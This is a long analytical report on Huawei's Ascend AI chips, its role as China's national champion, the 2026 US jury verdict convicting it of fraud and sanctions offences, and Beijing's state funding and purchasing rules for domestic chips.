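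The Council on Foreign Relations expected no Huawei chip to beat Nvidia's H200 until the 960 arrived in late 2027, with broad availability in 2028. The 960DT should have twice the H200's memory bandwidth and very slightly more computing power, so that forecast will prove too pessimistic about Huawei if customers can buy the chip in quantity in the first half of 2027. In a separate projection, the Council put Huawei's total computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2027 figure depends on Nvidia's output growing about twice as fast as Huawei's that year.

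*Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, gives a much earlier date for Chinese AI processors, 2027 to 2028. The date refers to when China's AI industry can become independent of foreign technology, and Huawei could become independent while still making slower chips than Nvidia. Futurum calls processors the hard part because SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines. To support its date, it cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. That growth shows demand but doesn't establish independence, because many of the chips sold in that period contained foreign dies and memory. If the 960DT still needs South Korean memory in 2028, Futurum's date will have been too early.

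Other predictions concern what Chinese labs will do with the chips. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers would prefer to train on Western chips when they could get them. A lab with access to Nvidia chips could prove this wrong by choosing Ascend for its flagship model. Shan and Patel predict that DeepSeek will soon run mainly on Huawei's technology. This could happen even if Huawei trails by four years, because DeepSeek may be unable to buy better chips. If Chinese models stay three to six months behind American ones over the next two years, the hardware lag will have mattered less than Wei Sun of Counterpoint thinks it could.

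## Huawei as China's national champion in AI

A national champion is a company that a state favours because it relies on that company to lead a strategic industry. The state need not own the company, and it can back several in the same industry. The usual signs are government help, a protected home market and, in return, the company's commitment to national policy. Huawei shows all three to some degree, though it is privately held and has Chinese competitors. The evidence that Beijing favours Chinese chips over American ones is much stronger than the evidence that it favours Huawei over other Chinese chipmakers.

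### State support and private ownership

In May 2026, days before President Trump's state visit, China's most-watched television news programme showed a Huawei chip laboratory in Shanghai that the public had never seen. The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (2026) called Huawei a national champion and interpreted the broadcast as a signal to the United States. The motive is open to interpretation, but state television is very unlikely to have shown the laboratory without official approval.

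The government has also helped in more practical ways. Fortune (2025) reported that China had invested even more in its technology industry since the export controls began, and that Huawei was at the forefront of the push for self-sufficiency. When Huawei had to sell Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in 2020, the buyers included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen.

Beijing also protects Huawei's home market. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a Chinese ban on American AI chips meant to promote domestic ones. The ban keeps out Huawei's strongest competitor, but it also helps Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit. Priority access to scarce parts would be better evidence that the government favors Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets most of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory, but that could be due to Huawei's size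 rather than a government order.

Huawei's leaders openly endorse the national goal. Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), one of the company's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that China had to become self-sufficient in chips, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI危機* (2026). Huawei has also put Chinese customers ahead of its plans for worldwide sales. This may reflect a duty to serve China first, but any company that could sell everything it made at home for rising prices would do the same. At the same event, Xu said that business people wanted both governments to stay out of markets, even though Huawei benefits from Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia.

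The main argument against calling Huawei a national champion is its ownership. Almost every eligible employee can get a stake that pays a yearly dividend, according to China.com's *华为轮值董事长在《时代》撰文* (2026). Legally, a trade-union committee holds nearly all the shares for the employees, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder and chief executive, owns less than 1%. SMIC, by contrast, has large state-backed shareholders. But Chinese trade unions belong to a federation led by the Communist Party, so the arrangement doesn't prove that Huawei is independent.

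Foreign suspicion of Huawei's ties to the state is much older than its AI business. When Ren met journalists in January 2019, the first question in the South China Morning Post's *Transcript* was about his military service and whether those ties were affecting the company's future.

### Sanctions and recovery

The first Trump administration tried to limit sales of Huawei's telecoms equipment in the United States and other countries because of cybersecurity concerns. *Backfire* (Balbontin, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the administration later used export controls to try to destroy the company for doing business with Iran.

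On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List, its export blacklist. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to Huawei, and its new phones lost access to Google's apps. On 21 May Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, answered questions from Chinese journalists. One of them mentioned a photograph Ren liked of a fighter aircraft full of bullet holes, according to Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media* (2019).

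Until 2020, Huawei could still design its own chips, including the first Ascend processors, and have TSMC make them. In May of that year, the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology, and in August it tightened them to stop Huawei from buying similar chips designed by others. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last legal shipments in September.

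The effect on sales came a year later because Huawei had stockpiled chips. Revenue reached a record 891.4 billion yuan in 2020, then fell almost 29% in 2021, partly because Huawei sold Honor. By 2025 it had recovered to 880.9 billion yuan, only about 1% below the record, according to the 21st Century Business Herald's *华为高层内部万字长文曝光* (2026). The company also came to depend much more on China, which provided about 52% of its revenue in 2018 and about 71% in 2024.

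Huawei kept spending heavily on research throughout. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the annual figure of more than $27 billion is:

27 billion × 6.7 ≈ 181 billion yuan

That is just over a fifth of its 2025 revenue. The money also pays for work on phones, networks and cars, so the total doesn't show how much Huawei spends on Ascend.

NPR visited Shenzhen in May 2026 and saw little outward sign of the long American campaign against Huawei (WUGA, *How China's telecom giant Huawei pivoted after facing U.S. sanctions*, 2026). But Huawei's recovery relied partly on outside technology. It kept obtaining Ascend dies from TSMC illicitly, in what the research firm Rhodium Group calls the "Sophgo subterfuge", after the Chinese chip designer that allegedly placed the orders. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

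### Ren Zhengfei's interview with The New York Times

Keith Bradsher and Adam Satariano of The New York Times interviewed Ren, who is 82, at Huawei's Shenzhen headquarters in October 2026. The newspaper published the interview on 26 November under the headline *Trump Tried to Cripple Huawei. Now It Is Central to China's A.I. Push*. After the interview but before its publication, a New York jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud, and the United States restricted chip rentals, so Ren's remarks are not a response to either event.

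Ren asked reporters to thank Trump for pushing Huawei and China into self-reliance. "Pass on our thanks to him," he said, and asked them to share the story of the "Trump Corridor". Stan explains that this is Huawei executives' name for a gilded hallway at the headquarters. Ren also said that Huawei became "a company of our own country" after the American crackdown, and predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips.

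The thanks may have been partly a joke, but Huawei takes the argument behind them seriously. In June Xu had also credited the American restrictions with strengthening China's chip industry, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*. Balbontin concludes that Huawei is more innovative now than before the sanctions, and ITIF adds that Washington underestimated how much the Chinese government would support the company.

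In November, Xu told American readers a different story in an essay for *Time* (2026). The essay, in a Chinese translation by the news site Guancha, presents Huawei as a self-made company that paid for its research by selling products, and it doesn't mention the sanctions. In the 1990s, Huawei sold telephone exchanges for about 1,000 yuan a line, compared with about 3,000 for Western ones, and still made a margin of more than 20%. The essay also credits IBM, which Huawei paid nearly $600 million between 1997 and 2006 to help reorganise its product development.

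Huawei's research labs began working on AI in 2016, three years before the US blacklisted the company, and Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018. The sanctions therefore didn't cause Huawei to develop Ascend, but they may have made it more important by giving Chinese customers a reason to want a supplier that Washington could not cut off.

Ren has an interest in persuading Americans that sanctions on Huawei have failed, because Washington might then let the company use TSMC again or buy South Korean memory legally. But he has reason to want the controls on Nvidia kept, because Ascend would face much stronger competition if Chinese labs could buy Blackwell chips freely. Jensen Huang also called the export controls a failure in 2025, but Nvidia wants to sell to China. Since the two men want different policies, their agreement is slightly better evidence than either statement alone,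 though both companies gain if Washington stops believing that export controls work.

A confident message also helps Huawei in China. Customers are more likely to pay to move their software to Ascend if they expect the chips to keep improving, and officials are more likely to support a company that seems to be succeeding. Huawei isn't publicly traded, so Ren wasn't trying to raise its share price.

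The claims differ in how easily outsiders can check them:

- **Huawei recovered from the sanctions.** Its revenue and research spending support this.
- **Huawei became "a company of our own country".** This is true of its sales, which now come mostly from China. It is only partly true of its chips, since the Ascend 910C contains foreign memory and many of its dies came from TSMC. If Ren meant loyalty to the state, no public figure can settle it.
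- **The sanctions made Huawei and China stronger.** Nobody can observe how Huawei would have done without them. It might have kept TSMC as its manufacturer and sold far more Ascends.
- **China will overtake the United States in chips.** Ren gave no date, so no result could prove the prediction wrong. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay behind Nvidia until at least 2030, which is compatible with it.

Ren used to sound much less confident. Geopolitechs' *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei* published remarks in which Ren told coaches and students at a programming contest that 99% of Chinese companies could work with the United States and had more computing power than Huawei, and that "we are still struggling". In a June 2025 interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, Ren warned against reading too much into Huawei's progress (Fortune, 2025).

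In July 2026 Ren was still talking about Huawei's survival. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026) reported that he considered the company's new approach to chip design, which includes LogicFolding, crucial to that survival because it does not need extreme ultraviolet machines. According to DIGITIMES's *Huawei founder endorses Tau Law as sole path for post-Moore chip development* (2026), Ren said the aim was to find a sustainable way to improve chips, not to disrupt the existing industry.

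Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist went further in August, warning that Nvidia and other Western companies were approaching insurmountable physical limits, according to *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. If that were true, Huawei would have a much better chance of catching up, but TSMC and Nvidia both still plan denser chips.

A former FBI agent testified at the trial that Ren, in an interview, had suggested that Huawei had no direct dealings with Iran and respected intellectual property, according to Law360's *Huawei Founder Played It Cool In FBI Interview, Jury Hears*. The verdict is hard to reconcile with that account, although Ren was not a defendant.

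### Guo Ping's plan to become like Nvidia

Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, described the company's AI strategy to newly hired graduates in a talk that Huawei released in September 2026. Guo said Huawei's goal in computing is to become Nvidia. It wants to help customers build excellent models and to make any model in the world run efficiently on its Ascend chips, Kunpeng general-purpose processors and SuperPoDs. Zhou (2026) translated the talk into English in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*.

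This strategy explains why Huawei prepared CANN for DeepSeek's V4 before the release. Each popular model that runs well on Ascend gives other companies a reason to buy the chips, even if Huawei earns nothing from the model. Guo also hopes rapid progress in AI will weaken Nvidia's CUDA advantage, and has cited DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng in support. The AI agent that helped the Shenzhen engineers tune V4-Pro for Ascend is a small early example of such progress.

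Guo made exceptions for other parts of the company. Huawei Cloud must have its own competitive models, and the phone and self-driving businesses would be better off with their own, partly because most open models come without the data needed to develop them further. So Huawei would both supply DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and compete with them in selling AI services. A lab that moves to Ascend has to consider whether Huawei would favour its own cloud when chips are scarce.

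Huawei's own models are not yet strong competitors. Guo admitted that the company had started early on large models but failed to lead, and credited Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi with the breakthroughs. Becoming the supplier for other companies' models is a sensible plan for a company in that position.

Guo was also more cautious than Ren about how China compares. Guo said China was behind in computing power, roughly equal in talent, and stronger in applying AI to industrial data. Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* reports that Guo talked of narrowing the Ascend 950's gap with competitors through better architecture and large clusters. Guo thought that companies under sanctions usually end up "in jungle" or "in prison", in Zhou's translation, and that Huawei was opening a third path by striving to survive. Guo said China's 1.4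 billion people were a large enough market for that, and that Huawei's internal capabilities limited it more than outside pressure did.

### Eric Xu on the pace of Chinese AI

In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September proposing coordinated limits on frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing rejected the calls, although China's minister of state security had just warned that AI could threaten the country's political regime.

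Xu took a similar position on 17 September, telling reporters that American companies have so much computing power that they may perceive risks that Chinese developers can't, and that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too. Xu also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks, according to Stan's *'Speed up their pace'* (2026). Huawei published the exchange itself on 5 October, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026).

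The premise has some independent support. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs might see more dangerous things because AI was advancing faster there. But Xu's conclusion doesn't follow, because Chinese developers can learn about many risks from American test results and incident reports without first building equally dangerous models. If DeepSeek's researchers are right that China is only three to six months behind, Chinese labs should also, at their present pace, meet the same problems soon.

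Xu has a commercial reason to want Chinese labs to go faster, since they would need more chips. Huawei already can't meet their demand, so a faster pace would mainly lengthen the queue for Ascend chips and strengthen Huawei's case for more factory capacity and memory.

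## The US jury verdict against Huawei

On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 criminal counts. The jurors found that the company had conspired to steal trade secrets, deceived banks about its business in Iran and violated US sanctions. They acquitted it of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge (Sisak and Neumeister, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, Associated Press, 2026).

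The jury also convicted three subsidiaries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). They are the Chinese phone maker Huawei Device and two American companies, Huawei Device USA and Futurewei. No individual stood trial. The alleged conduct took place mainly between 2000 and 2019, and none of the charges concerned Ascend.

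### The offences

The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud* lists the crimes Huawei was convicted of. The definitions below are simplified from the statutes and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020).

| Offence | What prosecutors had to prove | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | An agreement to take or knowingly receive trade secrets for the benefit of someone other than the owner, knowing or intending that this would harm the owner, and at least one act to carry it out | Guilty |
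| Bank fraud | A deliberate scheme to get money or other property from a bank through false statements that could influence its decisions | Guilty |
| Wire fraud | A similar scheme against any victim, using electronic communications across state or national borders | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to commit wire and bank fraud | An agreement to commit those frauds | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | An agreement to obstruct a government agency by deceit, and at least one act to carry it out | Guilty |
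| Sanctions violations, and conspiracy to commit them | Wilfully causing American goods or services to reach Iran without a licence, or agreeing to do so | Guilty |
| Money laundering conspiracy | An agreement to move money into or out of the United States to promote a crime | Guilty |
| Racketeering conspiracy | An agreement to use income from a pattern of crimes to build or run an enterprise | Not guilty |
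| Conspiracy to obstruct justice | An agreement to corruptly impede an official proceeding, here a grand jury investigation | Not guilty |

The 2020 indictment had 16 counts, and accounts of the verdict don't explain what happened to the other four. They were probably additional fraud or sanctions counts, because the jury reached a verdict on every type of offence in the indictment.

Prosecutors did not charge Huawei with espionage, although The Jerusalem Post used the word in its headline. Under US law, economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

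Huawei could commit the sanctions offences without shipping anything American to Iran. A dollar payment between two foreign companies usually passes through a bank in the United States. If the payment supports business in Iran, the American bank is exporting a financial service there, and whoever knowingly causes this without a licence breaks the law. The money laundering charge is based on the same payments. Prosecutors only had to show that the defendants agreed to move the money across the US border to promote a crime, not that the money came from one.

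### Alleged thefts of technology

Prosecutors accused Huawei of taking technology from six companies not named in the indictment. Sisak and Neumeister, citing court records, list five victims: Cisco, Motorola Solutions, T-Mobile, Quintel and Fujitsu.

In the oldest episode, in 2002, Futurewei sold routers in the United States that contained source code copied from Cisco. When Cisco sued, a neutral expert found that Huawei had misappropriated at least one routine. Huawei recalled the routers, but according to the indictment it also erased their memory and sent them to China before Cisco could examine them.

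The better-known case involves a phone-testing robot that T-Mobile refused to sell or license to Huawei. T-Mobile did let selected Huawei employees into its laboratory under confidentiality agreements. Prosecutors said these employees sent photographs and technical details to engineers in China who were building their own robot. In May 2013 one of the employees carried a robot arm out in a laptop bag, and a visiting Huawei engineer measured and photographed it before T-Mobile got it back.

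In another case, an antenna company gave Huawei and Futurewei a confidential presentation on 21 September 2009. Futurewei filed a provisional patent application on 30 October that allegedly relied largely on the company's technology. Prosecutors estimated that Huawei earned about $22 million from products that used the technology.

The strongest allegation that these episodes were more than the work of a few overeager employees is that Huawei launched a bonus programme in 2013 for obtaining competitors' confidential information. Prosecutors said employees could post the information on an internal website or send the most sensitive material to an encrypted mailbox, and a "competition management group" awarded monthly bonuses for the most valuable submissions.

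The allegation closest to Huawei's chip business concerned a Californian developer of solid-state drives. According to the indictment, a professor at a Chinese university licensed a prototype board containing the developer's chip without disclosing a contract with Huawei, then passed test results to Huawei. Solid-state drives are a different technology from the high-bandwidth memory that Ascend needs. Sisak and Neumeister list no drive developer among the five victims, so it is unclear how much the allegation mattered at trial.

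A guilty verdict on a conspiracy count doesn't normally show which episodes the jurors believed. They could have convicted Huawei without accepting all of these allegations.

### Iran, North Korea and the banks

Huawei did business in Iran through Skycom, a company registered in Hong Kong. According to the indictment, Huawei transferred its Skycom shares in November 2007 to another company that it secretly controlled, and from then on described Skycom as a local partner. Banks that believed this had less reason to treat Skycom's payments as part of Huawei's business in Iran. Between about 2010 and 2014, one international bank's American subsidiary cleared more than $100 million in Skycom-related transactions.

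News reports in late 2012 and early 2013 linked Huawei to Skycom and to attempts to sell embargoed American goods in Iran. Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and Ren Zhengfei's daughter, then asked to meet an executive of the bank. In a presentation in August 2013, she described the relationship with Skycom as "normal business cooperation". Prosecutors said that this and several other statements in the presentation were false, and that the bank kept Huawei as a customer partly because of them.

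Prosecutors also accused Huawei of supplying equipment that helped the Iranian government identify and detain protesters in Tehran in 2009. The accusation made the case more serious politically, but the sanctions counts were about banking services and the work of a US citizen employed by Skycom in Iran.

Huawei had also told another bank in 2013 that it had no business in North Korea. Its internal documents used the code "A9" for the country, and a supplier received a shipping instruction that year to leave Huawei's logo off goods going there. These documents are hard to explain as a misunderstanding because they suggest that employees knew what they needed to hide.

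### The defence and the mixed verdict

Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, argued that investigators had turned isolated wrongdoing by a few of more than 200,000 employees into a grand conspiracy. He said some witnesses were former employees "with a bone to pick" and much of the supposedly stolen material was already public: "You can't steal a secret that isn't a secret." Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licence fees, three-quarters of it to American companies, and had disciplined or dismissed employees who broke the rules. Heberlig also cited the recall of the routers as evidence of good faith.

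The argument about isolated employees was a better defence to the racketeering charge than to the others. Under US law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if its leaders didn't know about it. The jurors could therefore accept that Huawei wasn't corrupt throughout and still convict it of fraud.

To prove racketeering conspiracy, prosecutors had to show that Huawei had agreed to use the proceeds of a pattern of crimes to build its business. Huawei's acquittal on this charge means only that they failed to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, though Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, describes the acquittal as a rejection of the claim that Huawei had operated as a criminal enterprise.

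The obstruction acquittal is also narrow and doesn't settle what happened to the Cisco routers in 2003. On that count, prosecutors alleged that Huawei, after learning of the investigation in 2017, tried to move witnesses to China and destroy evidence about its business in Iran.

The jury convicted Huawei on most counts but acquitted it of racketeering, the broadest charge. Each side has described only the part of the verdict that suits it. A senior Justice Department official said Huawei had built its empire "on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception". Huawei said the racketeering acquittal "confirms that these allegations lack factual basis", according to Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026), and Heberlig called it a repudiation of the government's central narrative.

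Beijing doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the verdict. Sisak and Neumeister quote Chinese officials accusing the United States of "economic bullying" and of using national security as a pretext, but don't say when the officials made these remarks.

### From Meng's arrest to the trial

The case began in 2018, the year before the United States blacklisted Huawei, according to Freifeld's *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026). Canadian police arrested Meng in 2018 at the request of the United States, which announced its charges in early 2019. The Brooklyn verdict doesn't decide a separate 10-count case against two Huawei companies, which prosecutors in Washington state brought and the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Chinese Telecommunications Device Manufacturer and its U.S. Affiliate Indicted for Theft*.

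The Brooklyn prosecutors expanded their case against Huawei in February 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy* announced charges of racketeering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, which turned a dispute about Iran into one about how Huawei had grown.

Meng's case ended without a trial. On 24 September 2021 she signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case and later drop it if the defendant keeps to the terms. Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD* records that Meng admitted deceiving the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. She returned to China, China released two Canadians it had detained, and the United States dropped the charges against her. Huawei made no such deal and pleaded not guilty to every count.

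Huawei later asked Judge Ann Donnelly to dismiss the case, arguing that the charges were vague, premature and too focused on conduct outside the United States. Donnelly refused in July 2025, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025). She ruled only that the allegations were legally sufficient for a trial, not that they were true. The trial began in September 2026. The Washington Examiner predicted in *Huawei fraud trial set to begin over Iran dealings* that a conviction would be seen as a massive, if delayed, victory for the Trump administration.

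### Penalties and appeal

The court has set sentencing for 14 September 2027. The judge can fine Huawei, order it to forfeit property and make it compensate victims.

Sisak and Neumeister report that the penalties could reach billions of dollars. The amounts in the indictment don't get there on their own. For money laundering, the maximum fine can be twice the money involved, so if the court counted $100 million of Skycom transactions:

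2 × $100 million = $200 million

The fine for the trade-secret conspiracy can reach three times the value of the stolen secrets to Huawei, including the research costs it avoided. A total in the billions would therefore probably require a high estimate of what the technology was worth to Huawei, or of what it gained from deceiving the banks. Prosecutors have also lost their broadest claim to Huawei's property, forfeiture of the defendants' interests in the alleged criminal enterprise, which they had planned to seek only if the jury convicted on the racketeering count.

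Huawei says it will appeal. Federal defendants normally can't appeal until after sentencing, so an appeals court ruling is unlikely before 2028. Prosecutors can't appeal the two acquittals.

Huawei may repeat its objection that much of the conduct took place abroad. It could also challenge the fraud convictions under *Ciminelli*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that came up before the trial. In that case, the court held that depriving someone of information they need to make a decision isn't federal fraud unless the scheme aims at money or property. Huawei could argue that its banks lost only accurate information about a customer. Prosecutors can reply that Huawei used the lies to obtain banking services and access to funds. They can also cite *Kousisis*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a fraud victim need not lose money overall.

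### Consequences for Ascend

The verdict doesn't directly restrict the production or sale of Ascend chips. Most of the restrictions that matter for those chips, such as the loss of access to TSMC's factories, were already in place. The November rule on rented chips doesn't depend on the verdict.

Because Huawei has been convicted of violating US sanctions, the Export Control Reform Act now allows BIS to deny it export privileges for up to ten years. Suppliers can still apply for licences to sell to a blacklisted company, but a denial order could rule out most of the licences they can still get for Huawei. BIS does not appear to have announced one. An order would probably have little effect on Ascend production, which relies on SMIC's factories, Chinese memory and foreign memory that Huawei already can't legally buy.

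Huawei could afford a large fine. A $2 billion fine would be about 7% of the more than $27 billion that the company spends on research each year, and the United States might struggle to collect money held in China.

The charges in this trial did not cover the Ascend dies that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. A case about those dies would be more relevant to the chip business.

The effects on foreign companies are harder to predict, and Sisak and Neumeister call the effect on Huawei's global business unclear. Banks have the most obvious reason to be cautious, since the jury found that Huawei had lied to banks about the risks they are supposed to check. One had already dropped Huawei as a customer in 2017. But banks have known about the charges since 2019, so those most worried have probably already left. If more leave now, Huawei would mainly find it harder to finance sales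 abroad and collect payment for them. Inside China, Huawei can pay its suppliers in yuan through Chinese banks.

The verdict could hurt Huawei's plans to sell AI clusters overseas, because some governments exclude companies with a final fraud conviction from public contracts. The appeal may delay any such exclusion for years. Private data-centre companies abroad may worry more about US export rules. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate those rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with controlled American technology.

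The verdict probably changes very little for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. They can still buy Ascend chips legally in China, and if the conviction put off some foreign customers, Huawei could sell those chips to Chinese labs instead.

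## Beijing's drive for home-made chips

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted chip rentals in November 2026. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for the main parts of the country's chip industry to reach an advanced international standard by 2030, according to a company's 2026 Hong Kong listing document.

The latest plan, for electronics manufacturing from 2026 to 2030, came out on 15 September 2026. Its first priority for strengthening the industry's foundations is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Xinhua's *China's five-year plan to elevate electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026) gives two of the targets as annual revenue above 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and a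 research spending intensity of 3.5%. Both cover the whole electronics sector, including phones and computers, so little can be inferred from them about AI chips.

| Measure | Date | Size | Public basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | State fund |
| Big Fund, phase II | 2019 | 204.2 billion yuan | State fund |
| Big Fund, phase III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | State fund |
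| Limits on buying Nvidia's H20 and H200 | 2025 and 2026 | About 600,000 H200s held up | Press reports |
| Chinese chips only in state-funded data centres | Autumn 2025 | Not published | Press report |
| Cheaper power for data centres with Chinese chips | Autumn 2025 | Up to half the power bill | Press report |
| Shanghai's chip funds | January 2026 | 1.4 billion yuan | City government |
| Five-year plan for electronics | September 2026 | Sector-wide targets | Two central government bodies |
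| Threat of countermeasures | 17 November 2026 | No measure named | Ministry statements |

Beijing only threatened countermeasures after BIS announced its remote-access rule. It does not seem to have started a new chip programme in the weeks that followed.

### State investment funds

The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, buys stakes in chip companies. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026) gives the size of each phase, which add up as follows:

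138.72 + 204.15 + 344 = 686.87 billion yuan

That is about $100 billion raised over more than a decade, which is less than Huawei spends on research in four years at its current rate. Local governments and private investors have added more, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The six largest state banks proposed to contribute a total of 114 billion yuan to phase III, a third of its funding, based on the amounts in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

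The first two phases of China's Big Fund paid largely for factories. Phase II's biggest single investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC, and it holds about 8.73% of the memory maker CXMT, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Phases I and II together own about 23% of YMTC, another memory maker. Phase III has turned to advanced packaging, chipmaking equipment and materials, and AI processors. For example, it put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which makes machines for stacking chips and for the hybrid bonding of high-bandwidth memory.

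The Big Fund was also systematically reducing its chip holdings in 2026, according to Caixin, a Chinese business magazine. China Policy interprets this as a shift away from state-led support, but that may go too far, since phase I is old enough to be cashing in its investments and phase III is still making new ones. In June 2026 the fund also became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, 2026).

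Other state funds are much smaller. In July 2026, China Life, a state-owned insurer, planned a $737 million chip fund (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). Shenzhen launched a 5 billion yuan fund for chip start-ups in October 2025. Shanghai's government announced four chip funds that plan to invest 1.4 billion yuan and have identified 41 possible projects in the city, in fields such as memory, AI chips and packaging (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026, *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments*).

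Chip companies also raise money for one another. In June, several of them launched a private equity fund of 3.91 billion yuan (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, has stakes in 97 companies.

### Purchasing rules and cheaper power

Besides funding chipmakers, Beijing uses purchasing rules to give them customers. In autumn 2025 the government ordered new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, two sources told Reuters in a story carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). According to the story, regulators told projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

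The guidance covers much of the market because most Chinese data centres have received some state money, as investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025) points out. But the government never publicly announced the guidance, according to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*. So outsiders can't check what counts as state funding or how many exceptions regulators have made.

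Beijing also put pressure on private buyers. It limited imports of the H20 in 2025 and later withheld approval for H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar who advises China's foreign ministry, told Ng that one camp in China wanted to keep buying American chips for their performance and another wanted to concentrate on domestic ones. This disagreement matters less while few American chips are available to buy. Nvidia's revenue forecast of 17 November assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

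Chinese chips often use more electricity for the same work. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power costs by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. A 50% discount would offset the extra power cost of a system that uses twice as much electricity, but not that of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which used about four times as much energy as Nvidia's H800 in Huawei's own test.

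Huawei was already short of Ascend chips in September 2026, and these purchasing rules don't themselves add to the supply. At present they mostly guarantee that Chinese chipmakers can sell whatever they produce.

### Beijing's response to the remote-access rule

Two ministries responded on 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning that Washington was applying its laws to business between other countries. Guo said China would take "necessary" steps to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

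The commerce ministry was more specific about retaliation but made it conditional. "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures," a spokesperson said in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed and called for consultation.

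A summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump was only days away, as Stanciuc noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026), which may explain the cautious wording. The rule took effect on 19 November anyway, so the ministry could say its condition had been met. There seem to be no reports of a specific countermeasure by early December.

China could retaliate with export controls on critical minerals. It suspended these controls for one year in November 2025, while the United States cut tariffs and delayed some restrictions on Chinese subsidiaries. Neither ministry mentioned minerals in its reported remarks.

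### Chipmakers besides Huawei

Cambricon, a Shanghai-listed designer of AI chips, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham. That is about 18% of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's Ascend production. Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 chips by mid-2025, and Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 in use. The chips differ greatly in speed, so these counts can't be added up to measure computing power.

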